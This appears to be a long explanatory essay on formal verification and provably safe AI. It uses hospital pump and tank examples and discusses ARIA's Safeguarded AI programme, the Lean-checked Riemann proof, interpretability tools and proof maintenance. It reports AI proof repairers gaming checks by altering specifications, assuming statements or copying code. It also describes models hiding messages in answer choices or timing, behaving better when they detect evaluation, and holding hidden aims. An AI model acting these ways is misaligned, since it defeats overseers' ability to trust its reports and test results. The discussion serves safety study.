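Dickson also asks how anyone knows that a proof describes the machine in front of them. If a technician fitted a stronger compressor that added 0.3 bar a second, the certificate would remain valid for the old tank, but the modified tank could reach 10.1 bar. Ammann suggests using cryptography to tie each certificate to a particular system, but notes that people would also have to trust that nobody had tampered with the hardware. The objection still applies to remote systems, because the hospital can inspect its own tank but can't easily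 inspect a chatbot that runs on somebody else's computers.

### The claim that only proof can make AI safe

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who are also among the seventeen authors, had made a stronger claim a year earlier. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that proof is the only route to guaranteed control of AI that is more capable than people. Their argument has three steps:

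1. However intelligent an AI becomes, it can't prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible.
2. People can check a proof cheaply without trusting the AI that wrote it.
3. If no proof of safety exists, a hostile AI will very likely find a weakness and exploit it.

They therefore want hardware that won't operate without a proof. This would extend Necula and Lee's proof-carrying code from packet filters to drones, chip factories and machines that make DNA. Such hardware would block every stage of a terrorist's attempt to release an AI-designed virus, from designing the virus to flying the drones that spread it.

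Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the programs controlling such systems will generally not be neural networks, which are too messy to verify. Instead, AI would discover useful methods, and people would run them as verified code. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) conjectures that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge people will be able to extract this way, which could make superintelligent AI easier to control. As with the pedestrian detector, though, some abilities may have no reasonably short program.

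The first step of the argument is true of mathematics, but an action that is impossible in a model may be possible in the world. No AI can make 9.8 + 0.2 exceed 10, but an AI that also controlled the heating could burst the tank by warming the room. The third step makes this problem worse, because if a hostile AI finds every weakness, it will also find whatever the world model leaves out. Ammann limits the proposal to AI that can't discover and exploit new physical principles, which excludes the most extreme version of the problem.

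A system can also be safe even if nobody has proved that it is. If "guaranteed" means "proved", then it is true by definition that only proof can guarantee safety. Whether unproved systems will fail against very capable attackers depends on what those attackers can do.

The dispute over DNA shows that the feasibility of a safety proof depends on exactly what it must prove. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted AI to design a biological molecule only if it was provably safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds replied that this would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro then explained, in a comment under Ammann's post, that a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else. This answers the objection, but the proof no longer shows that the permitted sequences are safe.

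Ammann proposes a theorem of intermediate difficulty. Somebody would compare every protein that a virus can make with every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair lets the virus into a cell, the virus can't infect anyone. The test would reject some helpful gene therapies and miss some dangers. For example, Dickson mentions that someone could use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert harmful DNA directly into a cell. Ammann says a full system built on the test is beyond current capabilities.

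### "Causes no serious harm to people"

Now suppose the hospital wants an AI that answers any question from its staff, and wants a proof that the AI "causes no serious harm to people". The world model would have to cover what staff do with the answers and how that affects patients.

Dickson describes how far science is from an exact model of this kind. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately simple cell of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them more complicated. A model also needs data on its starting state, and mapping one-millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes.

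Ammann's reply about limits helps with some of the biology. A doctor doesn't need to simulate a patient's cells to identify a dose that is almost certainly too small to matter. People's decisions are harder to limit. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable, and note that such a model would be a general AI. They suggest allowing for many possible human responses without predicting which will occur, as the tank's model does with the wards' use of air.

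This causes little trouble for the tank, because using air can only lower the pressure. But if the model allows a nurse to respond to any message in any way, it includes futures in which the nurse reads "good morning" and gives a fatal overdose, so the verifier cannot approve any message. If the modeller includes only the responses of sensible, well-rested nurses, the verifier may approve many messages, but the model will sometimes be false. Nobody has shown how to model people in a way that covers what they actually do and still lets the verifier approve enough messages to be useful.

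Dickson's objection still holds here, and Ammann largely concedes it. She thinks the approach suits domains that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but does not consider it promising for chatbots or for problems that depend on what individual people do. In a comment under her post, Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates describe closed, well-understood domains when they argue that the approach is feasible, but general AI when they argue that it is necessary. The complaint seems fair. If Tegmark and Omohundro are right that only proof can guarantee safety, and Ammann is right about chatbots, then nobody can guarantee that a chatbot is safe.

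Another way to limit the danger is to restrict what the AI can output. Ammann worries that an AI could hide a message or a harmful effect in its choice between several correct answers. At a gauge reading of 8.8 bar, for example, the tank's verifier approves any whole number of seconds from 0 to 5. By choosing among these six, the AI could send about 2.6 bits of hidden information with each request. The hospital could instead ask for the longest safe run and require a proof that the answer is unique. The only right answer is then 5, so the AI can only give it or decline, which conveys at most one bit.

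One reader of Ammann's post noted that an AI might still send information by varying how long it takes to answer. Another asked how much economically valuable work has a unique answer that anyone can verify. A nurse's question about how to calm a frightened patient has no such answer. Restricting outputs can therefore protect the hospital from an untrustworthy AI, but mostly by giving up the open-ended help the hospital wanted.

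### Why a list of harms may never be complete

Even with a perfect world model, somebody would have to define "serious harm". People could list harms, but they would probably leave some out. The tank's specification covers pressure but not noise, so it would allow a controller that ran the compressor all night and kept the patients next door awake. Somebody could add noise to the list, then later find that it also omits vibration or the electricity bill. Forbidding every side effect wouldn't work either, because anything useful the AI does will have some.

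Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* (2024) is a list of suggested projects. In the comments, Hatfield-Dodds bet that by the end of 2026 nobody would have designed a mechanical lock, proved that no one could pick it, and built at least three. The participants soon began discussing what "pick" meant, even though a lock is much simpler to specify than a patient's welfare. One asked whether a custom-built device that opened the lock in some unexpected way would count, and assumed that a robot arm taking the master key out of Hatfield-Dodds's pocket would not.

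Lawyers and economists know this problem from contracts. A contract can't cover every situation, because the parties can't foresee them all and trying to would cost too much. Economists call such contracts incomplete. They still work reasonably well, since people share many expectations and a court can fill in what the parties left out. If a contractor promises to deliver boxes to a ward by noon, nobody has to write that he mustn't push a patient out of the way. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield applied this comparison to AI in 2018. A proof checker, unlike a court, doesn't fill in what was left out. It accepts any valid proof that the boxes arrive by noon, even if the robot delivering them knocks a patient over.

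People also disagree about what counts as harm. A strong sedative spares a patient pain but may leave her unable to talk to her family on her last day. Doctors, patients and relatives may disagree about whether to use it, even when they agree on the medical facts. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to set the acceptable risks through collective deliberation. For self-driving cars, they suggest a "rulebook" that ranks the rules, so that a car could cross a solid line to avoid a child. Somebody still has to choose the ranking, but a formal specification makes that choice visible, so outsiders can challenge it.

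Most definitions of harm also compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. A specification could compare an AI's action with doing nothing. By that standard, an AI that noticed an overdose and kept quiet would have done no harm, because the patient would have received the same dose without it. Comparing the AI with a good doctor gives the opposite answer, but then the specification has to define a good doctor.

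The hospital could use something measurable in place of harm, such as the number of patients whose blood oxygen falls below 90%. This might track harm fairly well until an AI starts optimising for a low number, which it could achieve by moving the sensors or sending the sickest patients elsewhere. Dalrymple and colleagues recognise this danger, known as Goodhart's law. They also discuss learning a specification from people's choices, but several sets of values usually fit the same choices, even with unlimited data.

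The hospital could still avoid gaps in its specification by forbidding everything it has not explicitly allowed, as Omohundro proposes for DNA. This works for a machine with a short list of approved tasks, but an AI limited to answers approved in advance could not answer questions nobody had anticipated.

### ARIA's attempt to build it

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, ARIA, set out to test the proposal with its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple originally led. The programme began in mid-2024 with £59 million and is due to end in late 2027. Its goal was a "gatekeeper", an AI that would use scientific world models and proofs to reduce the risks from other AI systems. Some teams would build a language and software for writing models and checking certificates, and others would train AI to help experts use them. A third group would apply the results to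 real systems. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), the third group had nine teams.

ARIA (2025) planned to give one organisation an £18 million grant for the machine-learning work, but cancelled it later that year. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected. He thought they would soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA decided to spend the money on the software tools instead.

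It then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned mainly to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the plan changed because it had assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, which had proved wrong. By May 2026 Ammann had taken over from Dalrymple, who became an adviser. Ammann added in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. This obstacle differs from the ones Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds raised, because even a perfect gatekeeper at the hospital would do nothing about an AI that somebody else runs without one.

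Some of the best evidence for formal verification also comes from cybersecurity. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which verified components, such as seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. The world model can be much smaller here, since a theorem about who can read a patient's file doesn't require a model of the patient. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight such projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices.

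The programme's work on physical systems is at an earlier stage. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains has interviewed more than 80 specialists, built mathematical models of the process, and begun working with industrial partners. ARIA is still building and testing its main toolkit. Ammann still hopes to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices.

ARIA says it changed its plan because AI progressed quickly, not because world models failed, so the change is weak evidence for Dickson's view. But the change also delayed some of the experiments that could have proved him wrong.

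## Deciding what people must still understand

Suppose the hospital has tested its specification, rechecked the proof and gathered evidence for the proof's assumptions, but nobody there can explain how the pump's software works. The colleague who would refuse any machine that no one understands might accept the results of all this work and still object. Philosophers have debated similar objections for decades, mostly about computer simulations, medicines and mathematical proofs.

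### The case for relying on what works

A computer simulation, such as one that forecasts the weather, takes too many steps for anyone to retrace how it reached its result. In 2018 the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued that people can still be justified in believing the result if the process behind it is reliable, meaning that it usually gives the right answer. They named four grounds for judging a simulation reliable: engineers have checked its code and compared its output with measurements, the result survives changes to the model, similar simulations have worked before, and experts consider the method sound.

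Lean's proof checkers do fairly well by this standard, since they nearly always agree and one of them, con-leche, has its own correctness proof. But the experts in the fourth group still have to understand at least the logic that the checker applies.

The philosopher Alex John London made a similar argument about medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and it is still unclear how lithium stabilises mood. London thinks hospitals should judge an AI mainly by careful tests of how well it works, as they judge a drug. Insisting on an explanation could deprive patients of a more accurate system.

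A good explanation can also be wrong. In the 1980s doctors knew that extra heartbeats after a heart attack were a warning sign, and that certain drugs suppressed them, so it made sense to prescribe the drugs. In 1989 a trial found that patients who took two of these drugs died more than twice as often as patients who took a placebo.

Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that "interpretability" has no clear meaning, and that people usually want it for another purpose, such as preventing discrimination. They can often pursue that purpose directly. For example, to find out whether a dosing network undertreats women, a hospital can compare the network's doses for similar men and women without looking inside it.

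All these arguments assume that a system will behave in use as it did in tests. Unlike a drug in a trial, an AI might recognise that it is being tested and behave better. A long record of good behaviour in tests would then be poor evidence of how it will behave in use. A proof avoids this problem because it covers every permitted input, but nobody knows how to write "this AI has no hidden aims" as a formula about a network's weights.

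### What understanding adds

In the 1990s researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model consisted of readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowered the risk. Rich Caruana, who had trained a neural network on the same data, later explained that doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care reduced their death rate. The neural network was more accurate than the other models, but the researchers decided against using it on patients because it had probably learned the same pattern, and perhaps others that nobody could see.

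Nobody had thought to specify that asthma must not count as protective, but reading the rule was enough to reveal the problem. Someone who agrees with London could reply that the models accurately predicted deaths among patients who received the usual care, but a hospital needs to know what would happen to the patients it sent home. A trial of the models' recommendations would have shown this, though some patients with asthma might have died in it.

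People who know the mechanism can also predict what will happen outside the specified conditions. Suppose the pump's program stores each dose in hundredths of a millilitre, as a whole number that cannot exceed 65,535. The specification covers patients of up to 150 kg, who receive at most 4 ml per kilogram, so the largest dose is 600 ml, stored as 60,000. A 170 kg patient might need 680 ml, but 68,000 is over the limit, so the stored number wraps round to 2,464 and the pump delivers less than 25 ml. The theorem is still true, because this patient does not meet its precondition, but an engineer who knew how the program stores doses could have predicted the failure.

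The hospital could instead require the pump to reject any weight above 150 kg, and ask for a proof that it does. This is probably a better safeguard than relying on the right engineer being on duty, but it works only for conditions the pump can detect. If the pharmacy starts supplying the drug at twice the strength, the pump will run as before unless someone designed it to check the strength.

Understanding also helps people repair a system when something has gone wrong. A proof can narrow their search for the cause. If the pump delivers 68 ml an hour instead of 4, and the hospital has a proof that the software never does this, one of the proof's assumptions must be false. Somebody still has to know enough about compilers, processors and the ward to check those assumptions.

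### What people want from a proof

Pollack was replying to the computer scientists DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis, who based their 1979 argument on how mathematicians treat one another's proofs. They cited an estimate that mathematicians publish 200,000 theorems a year, most of which other people ignore. When a theorem attracts interest, colleagues read the proof, explain it to their students, look for a simpler version and use the result in their own work. Each of these is a chance to find a mistake, and people come to trust a theorem that survives them. DeMillo and his colleagues thought that proofs about programs would never go through this process, because such proofs are too long and dull for anyone to want to read.

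A computer can check a proof for invalid steps more thoroughly than any reader can. This answers the worry about mistakes, but mathematicians also read proofs for other reasons. In a 1994 essay, the mathematician William Thurston wrote that the purpose of mathematics is to advance human understanding, and that proofs are one means of doing so. He thought the controversy over the computer proof of the four-colour theorem arose because people wanted to know why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about whether the proof was correct.

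Thurston's own career is an example. In the 1970s he proved major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Other mathematicians soon began leaving the field, and some advised their students to avoid it because Thurston was "cleaning it out". The theorems were correct, but he had published them in a form that gave other people little to build on. When he moved to another subject, he put much more effort into teaching others how he thought about it.

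Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician, objects to machine-checked results in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Friedman believes the theorems that Lean accepts but calls this an appeal to authority. In Friedman's view, mathematicians know that a result is true only once they have studied it and convinced themselves. Lean spares them the work of doubting every step until the argument convinces them, but people learn a lot from that work. Someone who tries to imagine a straight line crossing a circle at three points soon sees why it can't, and ends up with a better mental picture of circles.

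Friedman also recalls describing a research problem to a famous mathematician, who quickly identified the extra conditions the theorem would need. Friedman and a supervisor had taken several months to find them. A proof checker can't help a hospital find missing conditions, because it accepts or rejects the statement it receives and doesn't suggest a better one.

The point about authority does less to support the colleague who distrusts the pump. Few mathematicians have worked through the proof of every theorem they use, and even if one engineer at the hospital understood the pump, everyone else would have to take the engineer's word for it. A proof checker's authority is at least easy to test, since anyone with a suitable computer can rerun the check.

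### How mathematicians confirmed the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 these arguments met a real case. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function. For real numbers s greater than 1, this is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The hypothesis is that

> For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2.

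The version of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean's library excludes s = 1, where the zeta function has no value but Lean has to assign one. The hypothesis matters because the places where the function equals zero determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages. The files also prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions.

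Other mathematicians began checking it within hours. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the results from that first day. All 175,187 files compiled without errors, and the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. The independent checker nanoda accepted the 62-gigabyte exported proof after 28 minutes, and con-leche accepted it after just over three minutes. The older version of con-leche that came with Lean had given no verdict because it could not handle one of the definitions in the proof.

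The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then dozens of people had compiled it. Two separate tools had confirmed that it proved the hypothesis exactly as Lean's library states it, and number theorists had vetted that statement before the proof existed.

A second proof, which mathematicians had treated in the traditional way, appeared on the same day as Alpöge's. Ravi Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, posted a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The number theorist Brian Conrad had been studying it closely for months, and it looked good so far. About eight hours later, according to Torres, Vakil added that several people had reported finding problems in it with the help of AI models. The draft was unfinished and the problems may be repairable, but months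 of expert reading had missed them, while a proof that nobody had read passed every check in about a day.

### What mathematicians understand about it

Some people need to know only that the theorem is true. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller devised a fast test for prime numbers that was guaranteed to be right only if the generalized Riemann hypothesis held. With a later refinement, a computer can prove a 100-digit number prime by repeating a simple calculation for every whole number from 2 up to about 106,000. The guarantee has been unconditional since November, and a programmer can rely on the test without reading Alpöge's proof.

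People who want to prove related theorems need to know how the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis works, and so far they understand it only in outline. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the proof into 14 components in three main stages.

The proof concerns a weighted count of the primes and their powers up to x, minus its expected value. Each nontrivial zero of the zeta function adds a wave to this difference, and if the zero has real part σ, the wave grows roughly as x^σ. At x = 10^20, a zero with real part 0.7 would produce a wave about 10,000 times as large as a zero with real part 0.5. The first stage, the hard one, proves that certain combinations of these differences stay below a limit that grows only slightly faster than √x, over long ranges of x. The second stage shows that a zero with real part above 1/2 would eventually make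 them exceed this limit, so no such zero exists. Because these zeros are symmetric about the line with real part 1/2, none can lie to the left of it either.

The last two stages use familiar methods. The first draws on a huge amount of modern number theory, and nobody has yet written a complete, readable account of it. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a 265-page guide to the original hypothesis, written with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen simpler hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. People can therefore explain why the inequality is enough, but for now they rely on Lean to verify that it is true. Alpöge had the early ideas but admits to lacking expertise in some of the mathematics that Claude used near the end.

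In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) ranked three results announced on 20 November by how "digested" they were. The most digested was a readable proof that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can blow up. Second was a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no external force, the case OpenAI had left open. Its general strategy is clear, but somebody still has to write it up properly. The least digested was the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis.

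The proof soon became much shorter. Jay (2026), a Chinese technology writer, reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that volunteers first tried deleting code the theorem did not use, but they could remove only about 8%, and the result would not compile. Luke Sernau of Anthropic, working with colleagues and Claude, then rewrote the whole proof in 76,000 lines. They also published a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines with explanations, whereas only one of the original files had comments. Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 600 days to read the original and less than three to read the shortest version. Rubinstein confirmed that six proof checkers accept the short version.

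Yu and Jia suggested in 2025 that AI-written proofs might resist this kind of compression. They want every proof to have at least one simplified version that suits the reader's abilities, but concede that some may not have one. The Riemann proof shows that an AI-written proof can be huge just because it is long-winded. Shortening a proof often requires understanding it, as Gross and colleagues found with small networks. But Claude did much of the work here, so it is unclear how much any person learned.

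Mathematicians still want an explanation. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes Sutherland as calling the proof a human triumph and saying that much work remained to understand its details. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that extracting the proof's ideas will take years, according to Torres. Number theorists also hope to use those ideas on other problems.

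This may become harder as more proofs arrive. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports Tao's warning that AI could produce proofs faster than people can absorb them. In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics, as many people say it has solved chess and Go. On Thurston's view of what proofs are for, AI could not solve mathematics just by publishing proofs that nobody understands.

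DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis were right that people would want to read, simplify and explain a proof they cared about. But they also thought people had to do this before they could trust the proof, which turned out to be wrong, at least in this case. Mathematicians trusted the Riemann proof within about a day, though they already knew the statement well, and the work of explaining the proof began afterwards.

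### How far interpretability can help

Someone studying the Riemann proof knows that the argument is complete and that each step follows from earlier ones. Every lemma also comes with a precise statement of what it establishes, whereas the parts of a trained network come with no description of what they do.

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to explain networks completely by splitting them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team now mostly does work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. The team has found complete explanations difficult to achieve and has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind. The researchers with the best access to large models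 no longer have complete explanation as their main goal, so the hospital should not expect a complete explanation of its dosing network.

Lindsey also gives a reason partial methods are becoming more important. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it for signs of trouble. But Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. If a model does more of its thinking without writing it down, people will have to look at its internal activity.

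*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to put a language model's internal state into English. While the model reads a sentence, its state at any point is a long list of numbers. A second model turns this list into a short English description, and a third tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. The researchers train these two models together and reward them when the reconstruction is close to the original. A description such as "the user is probably a nurse asking about a child" should help with the reconstruction if the state contains that information.

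The researchers used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They found cases in which Claude believed it was being evaluated but did not say so, and confirmed the findings with other methods. Such cases could make a good test record misleading. In another experiment, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately made to behave badly. Agents given the descriptions did better than agents without them, and sometimes succeeded without seeing the data that had caused the behaviour.

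The training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions. The two models could develop a private code in which "the user is a sailor" stands for some pattern that has nothing to do with sailors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, so this is not the usual outcome. But a reader can't tell from a single description whether it is true, and it might leave out an important fact.

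Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such tools, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. They are most useful to an assessor when they find something. If a description suggests that the model intends to deceive the nurse, the hospital can look for other evidence. But the model might still have an aim that the tool failed to describe, even if a thousand descriptions contain nothing suspicious.

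### Seven questions for an assessor

Suppose the supplier now offers the hospital an assistant based on a large language model. It reads patients' records, suggests doses and sends them to the pump. All its messages pass through ordinary code that the supplier has verified. The table shows how an assessor might sort the questions the hospital needs to ask.

| Question | What a proof can establish | What else can help | Verdict |
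|---|---|---|---|
| Can a malformed message corrupt the pump's memory? | That no message can, according to the model of the machine | Tests of whether the real machine fits the model | A proof answers it |
| Can the assistant change records that it may only read? | That the verified code blocks every such request | Attempts by testers to get around that code | A proof answers it |
| Can the pump exceed the dose limit? | That the software never requests more than the limit | A nurse's check that the limit is right, and measurements of the flow | A proof answers it |
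| Does the assistant usually suggest the right dose? | Nothing, because nobody can write the requirement as a formula | Trials that compare its suggestions with those of experienced doctors | Testing informs it |
| Why did it suggest this dose? | Nothing | Descriptions of its internal activity, confirmed by a second method | Interpretability informs it |
| What will it do with a patient unlike any in the trials? | Only that the dose stays within the limit | Trials with unusual cases, and whatever people know about the mechanism | Nothing yet settles it |
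| Does it have aims that it hides during tests? | Nothing | Interpretability tools, which might reveal such an aim but cannot rule it out | Nothing yet settles it |

The hospital can use the first three answers to limit the harm the last two problems could cause. Suppose the dose limit is 10 ml an hour and a patient needs 4. An assistant with a hidden aim could still choose 0 or 10, either of which might kill the patient, without violating any theorem. The hospital could have a nurse prescribe a dose first, and require a proof that the pump accepts only suggestions within 20% of it. The assistant could choose only doses from 3.2 to 4.8 ml an hour, whatever its aims. But if the nurse wrote 8 by mistake, the lowest dose the pump would accept would be 6.4, and the assistant could not correct the error.

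## Accepting a changed version or an AI-designed successor

Suppose the hospital accepts the pump, and a few months later the supplier sends a new version of its software. An engineer who understood the old version would have to study the new one, and trials of the old version are only indirect evidence about it. But the hospital still wants the same dose limit, so it can keep its specification and ask for a new proof. Reading all the trusted lines behind Chaudhuri and colleagues' proofs about Signal would take months, but nobody has to reread them for a new release unless they change.

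### One specification for many programs

Gross, Saraswat and colleagues (2026), in *lf-lean*, tried to get even more out of a single specification. Working at the company Theorem, they had AI models translate the 1,276 formal statements in *Logical Foundations*, a textbook on logic and programming, from Rocq into Lean. Someone would normally have to specify what counts as a correct translation of each statement. The team instead wrote a program, rocq-dove, that does this automatically:

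1. rocq-dove reads the original statement and generates a theorem that any correct translation must satisfy.
2. An AI model writes the translation in Lean.
3. Another tool converts the translation back into Rocq, so that both versions are in the same language.
4. The AI proves in Rocq that the two versions match.
5. rocq-dove checks the proof, the theorem it proves and the assumptions it uses.

People then have to define only what "match" means. The team's definition requires that a proof of either statement can be turned into a proof of the other, and that the corresponding parts of the two statements also match. The first condition is the obvious definition, but on its own it would make any two true statements match. "1 = 1" would then be a correct translation of "this compiler has no bugs" whenever the compiler had none.

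The models translated 1,237 statements, or 97%, without help. Of the remaining 39, six were very hard and blocked the other 33. A person solved the six in about 15 hours, and the models then finished the rest. The team estimates that experts would have needed 2.75 person-years to do everything by hand. It concludes that the human effort of defining correctness stays constant, however much code the AI translates.

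That conclusion depends on the task, because one definition of correctness can cover every program only if the new program should do exactly what the old one did. That condition covers making a program faster or reorganising it, but not adding a feature whose behaviour nobody has specified. The method also preserves mistakes, so if a pump program has the wrong dose limit, a perfect translation of it will too.

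Some of the human effort also grows with the length of the book. The 15 hours do not include building rocq-dove, and a book 100 times as long, with the same share of very hard statements, would have needed about 1,500 hours. Newer models would probably need less help, but real software is harder than a textbook.

### Why proofs break

A new version needs a new proof because proofs refer to details of the code. Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, changed small programs in ways that did not affect their output, then checked whether the old proofs still worked. One change moves code into a separate function:

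```
before:   lastDigit(n) = n mod 10

after:    lastDigit(n) = helper(n)
          helper(n)    = n mod 10
```

A proof that `lastDigit(n)` is below 10 might start by replacing `lastDigit(n)` with its definition. Before the change, this gives `n mod 10`, and a standard rule finishes the proof. After the change, it gives `helper(n)`, and the rule doesn't apply to that, so the proof fails.

When all or part of the code moved into a helper like this, only 4% of human-written proofs still worked, as did 13% to 27% of proofs by three specialised AI models. Most of the failures were trivial, though. Mandiga and Li tried changing a single name in each proof, which repaired 51 of 54 human-written proofs and 58 of 85 AI-written ones.

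A broken proof does not make the theorem false. If the old program P meets its specification, and the new program P′ always gives the same output, then P′ meets it too:

> if Post(x, P(x)) and P′(x) = P(x), then Post(x, P′(x)).

The supplier can therefore keep the old proof and add a proof that the two versions agree. Lean proved this agreement automatically for almost all of Mandiga and Li's changes. The exception was swapping two terms, such as changing a + b to b + a, where it succeeded in only 50 of 122 cases. Mandiga and Li withheld these proofs from their main test, which measured whether the old proofs would still work without them.

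Proofs can also break when the program hasn't changed. According to *Lean Refactor* (2026), new releases of Lean and its library often rename definitions, so many projects stay on one exact release. Of the 25 sets of instructions for rechecking proofs on the Artificial Wasteland site, only one named the release it needed. Those instructions still worked after a newer release broke the file. Another file also broke, and readers who followed its instructions, which didn't name a release, got three errors.

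An old release of Lean also keeps its old soundness bugs, such as the one behind the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The hospital could build the proof with the old release and replay the exported result in up-to-date checkers, as long as those checkers can still read the old format.

### What it takes to maintain seL4's proofs

The maintainers of seL4 have the longest experience of this. Their proofs grew from about 200,000 lines in 2009 to around 500,000 in 2015 (Trustworthy Systems, *Proof Statistics*) and now total well over a million (Heiser, *seL4*, 2026), although the kernel itself still has only 10,000 to 12,000 lines.

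Much of the growth comes from proving more properties on more kinds of hardware. Andronick (2019), in *A Million Lines of Proof About a Moving Target*, points out that "the seL4 proof" is really many proofs about many versions of the kernel. Proofcraft (2026), which maintains these proofs, finished proving in August that seL4 keeps information confidential on 64-bit Arm processors, more than two years after it proved the kernel correct on them.

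Heiser reports that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so doubling the specification roughly quadruples the effort. Splitting a system into ten independent parts could in theory cut the effort to a tenth, but seL4's parts depend on one another too much for this.

*Proof Robustness in the seL4 Verification* (Klein and Kolanski, 2021) describes how the maintainers limit the damage from changes. They prove most security properties about the abstract specification, so those proofs need no changes after many improvements to the C code. They also test the proofs automatically whenever someone changes the code, and record which proofs apply to which version. Changing the proofs is still extra work on top of changing the software. A talk at the seL4 Summit (2026) described how work on preventing timing leaks had broken many existing proofs, until the researchers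 found a different approach.

In another talk there, the engineering company ABB proposed isolating safety-critical functions so that engineers can update everything else without recertifying those functions. A pump built this way could get a new display without anyone redoing the proof about doses. But the keynote speaker Anjana Rajan warned that a system can be unpredictable even when every component behaves as proved. If the new display showed milligrams while the dosing code used millilitres, both parts could meet their specifications and the patient could still get the wrong dose.

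### AI as a proof repairer

Galois' older post *Proofs Should Repair Themselves* described automated proof repair as "little studied". AI has since made it much easier. For an experiment described in *Are we formal proofs yet?*, Spiwack (2026) wrote the specifications for a small logic-puzzle solver and had an AI write nearly all the code and every proof. When part of the program changed, the AI was good at finding and fixing the affected proofs, a job that people find slow and often painful.

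Spiwack guesses that the proofs cost about 100 times as much to generate as the program, and the work usually used up a week's AI allowance in under two days. It was faster than writing both by hand, but probably slower than writing only the program.

The AI also cheated by altering the specification, assuming statements it should have proved, and once copying the whole program to avoid proving that a reorganised version was equivalent. *CAPRI* (Woodcock, Leite and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens when an AI repairs failed Isabelle proofs. Isabelle accepted the results of 144 out of 180 attempts, but six of those results had changed text that the AI was supposed to leave alone. When the AI could edit only the proof, it made no forbidden changes and repaired 29 of 36 proofs, compared with 31 of 36 when it could edit the whole file. Lean's comparator tool gives the hospital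 similar protection.

AI does less well when a change undermines the main idea of a proof. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex worked best when it could follow existing patterns and was less effective when a proof needed a new structure.

Writing a new proof may sometimes be as easy as reusing the old one. *VeriPy Source-Preserving Verification and Compatibility Checking for Python Components* (2026) compared AI agents that could see the old proofs with agents that started from scratch. The agents with the old proofs succeeded on the first attempt in 12 of 24 trials, compared with 5 of 24 for the others. After further attempts, a gap remained for only one library, and it closed when both groups received the same information about that library. The experiment was small, but it suggests that brittle proofs matter less if an AI can easily write new ones.

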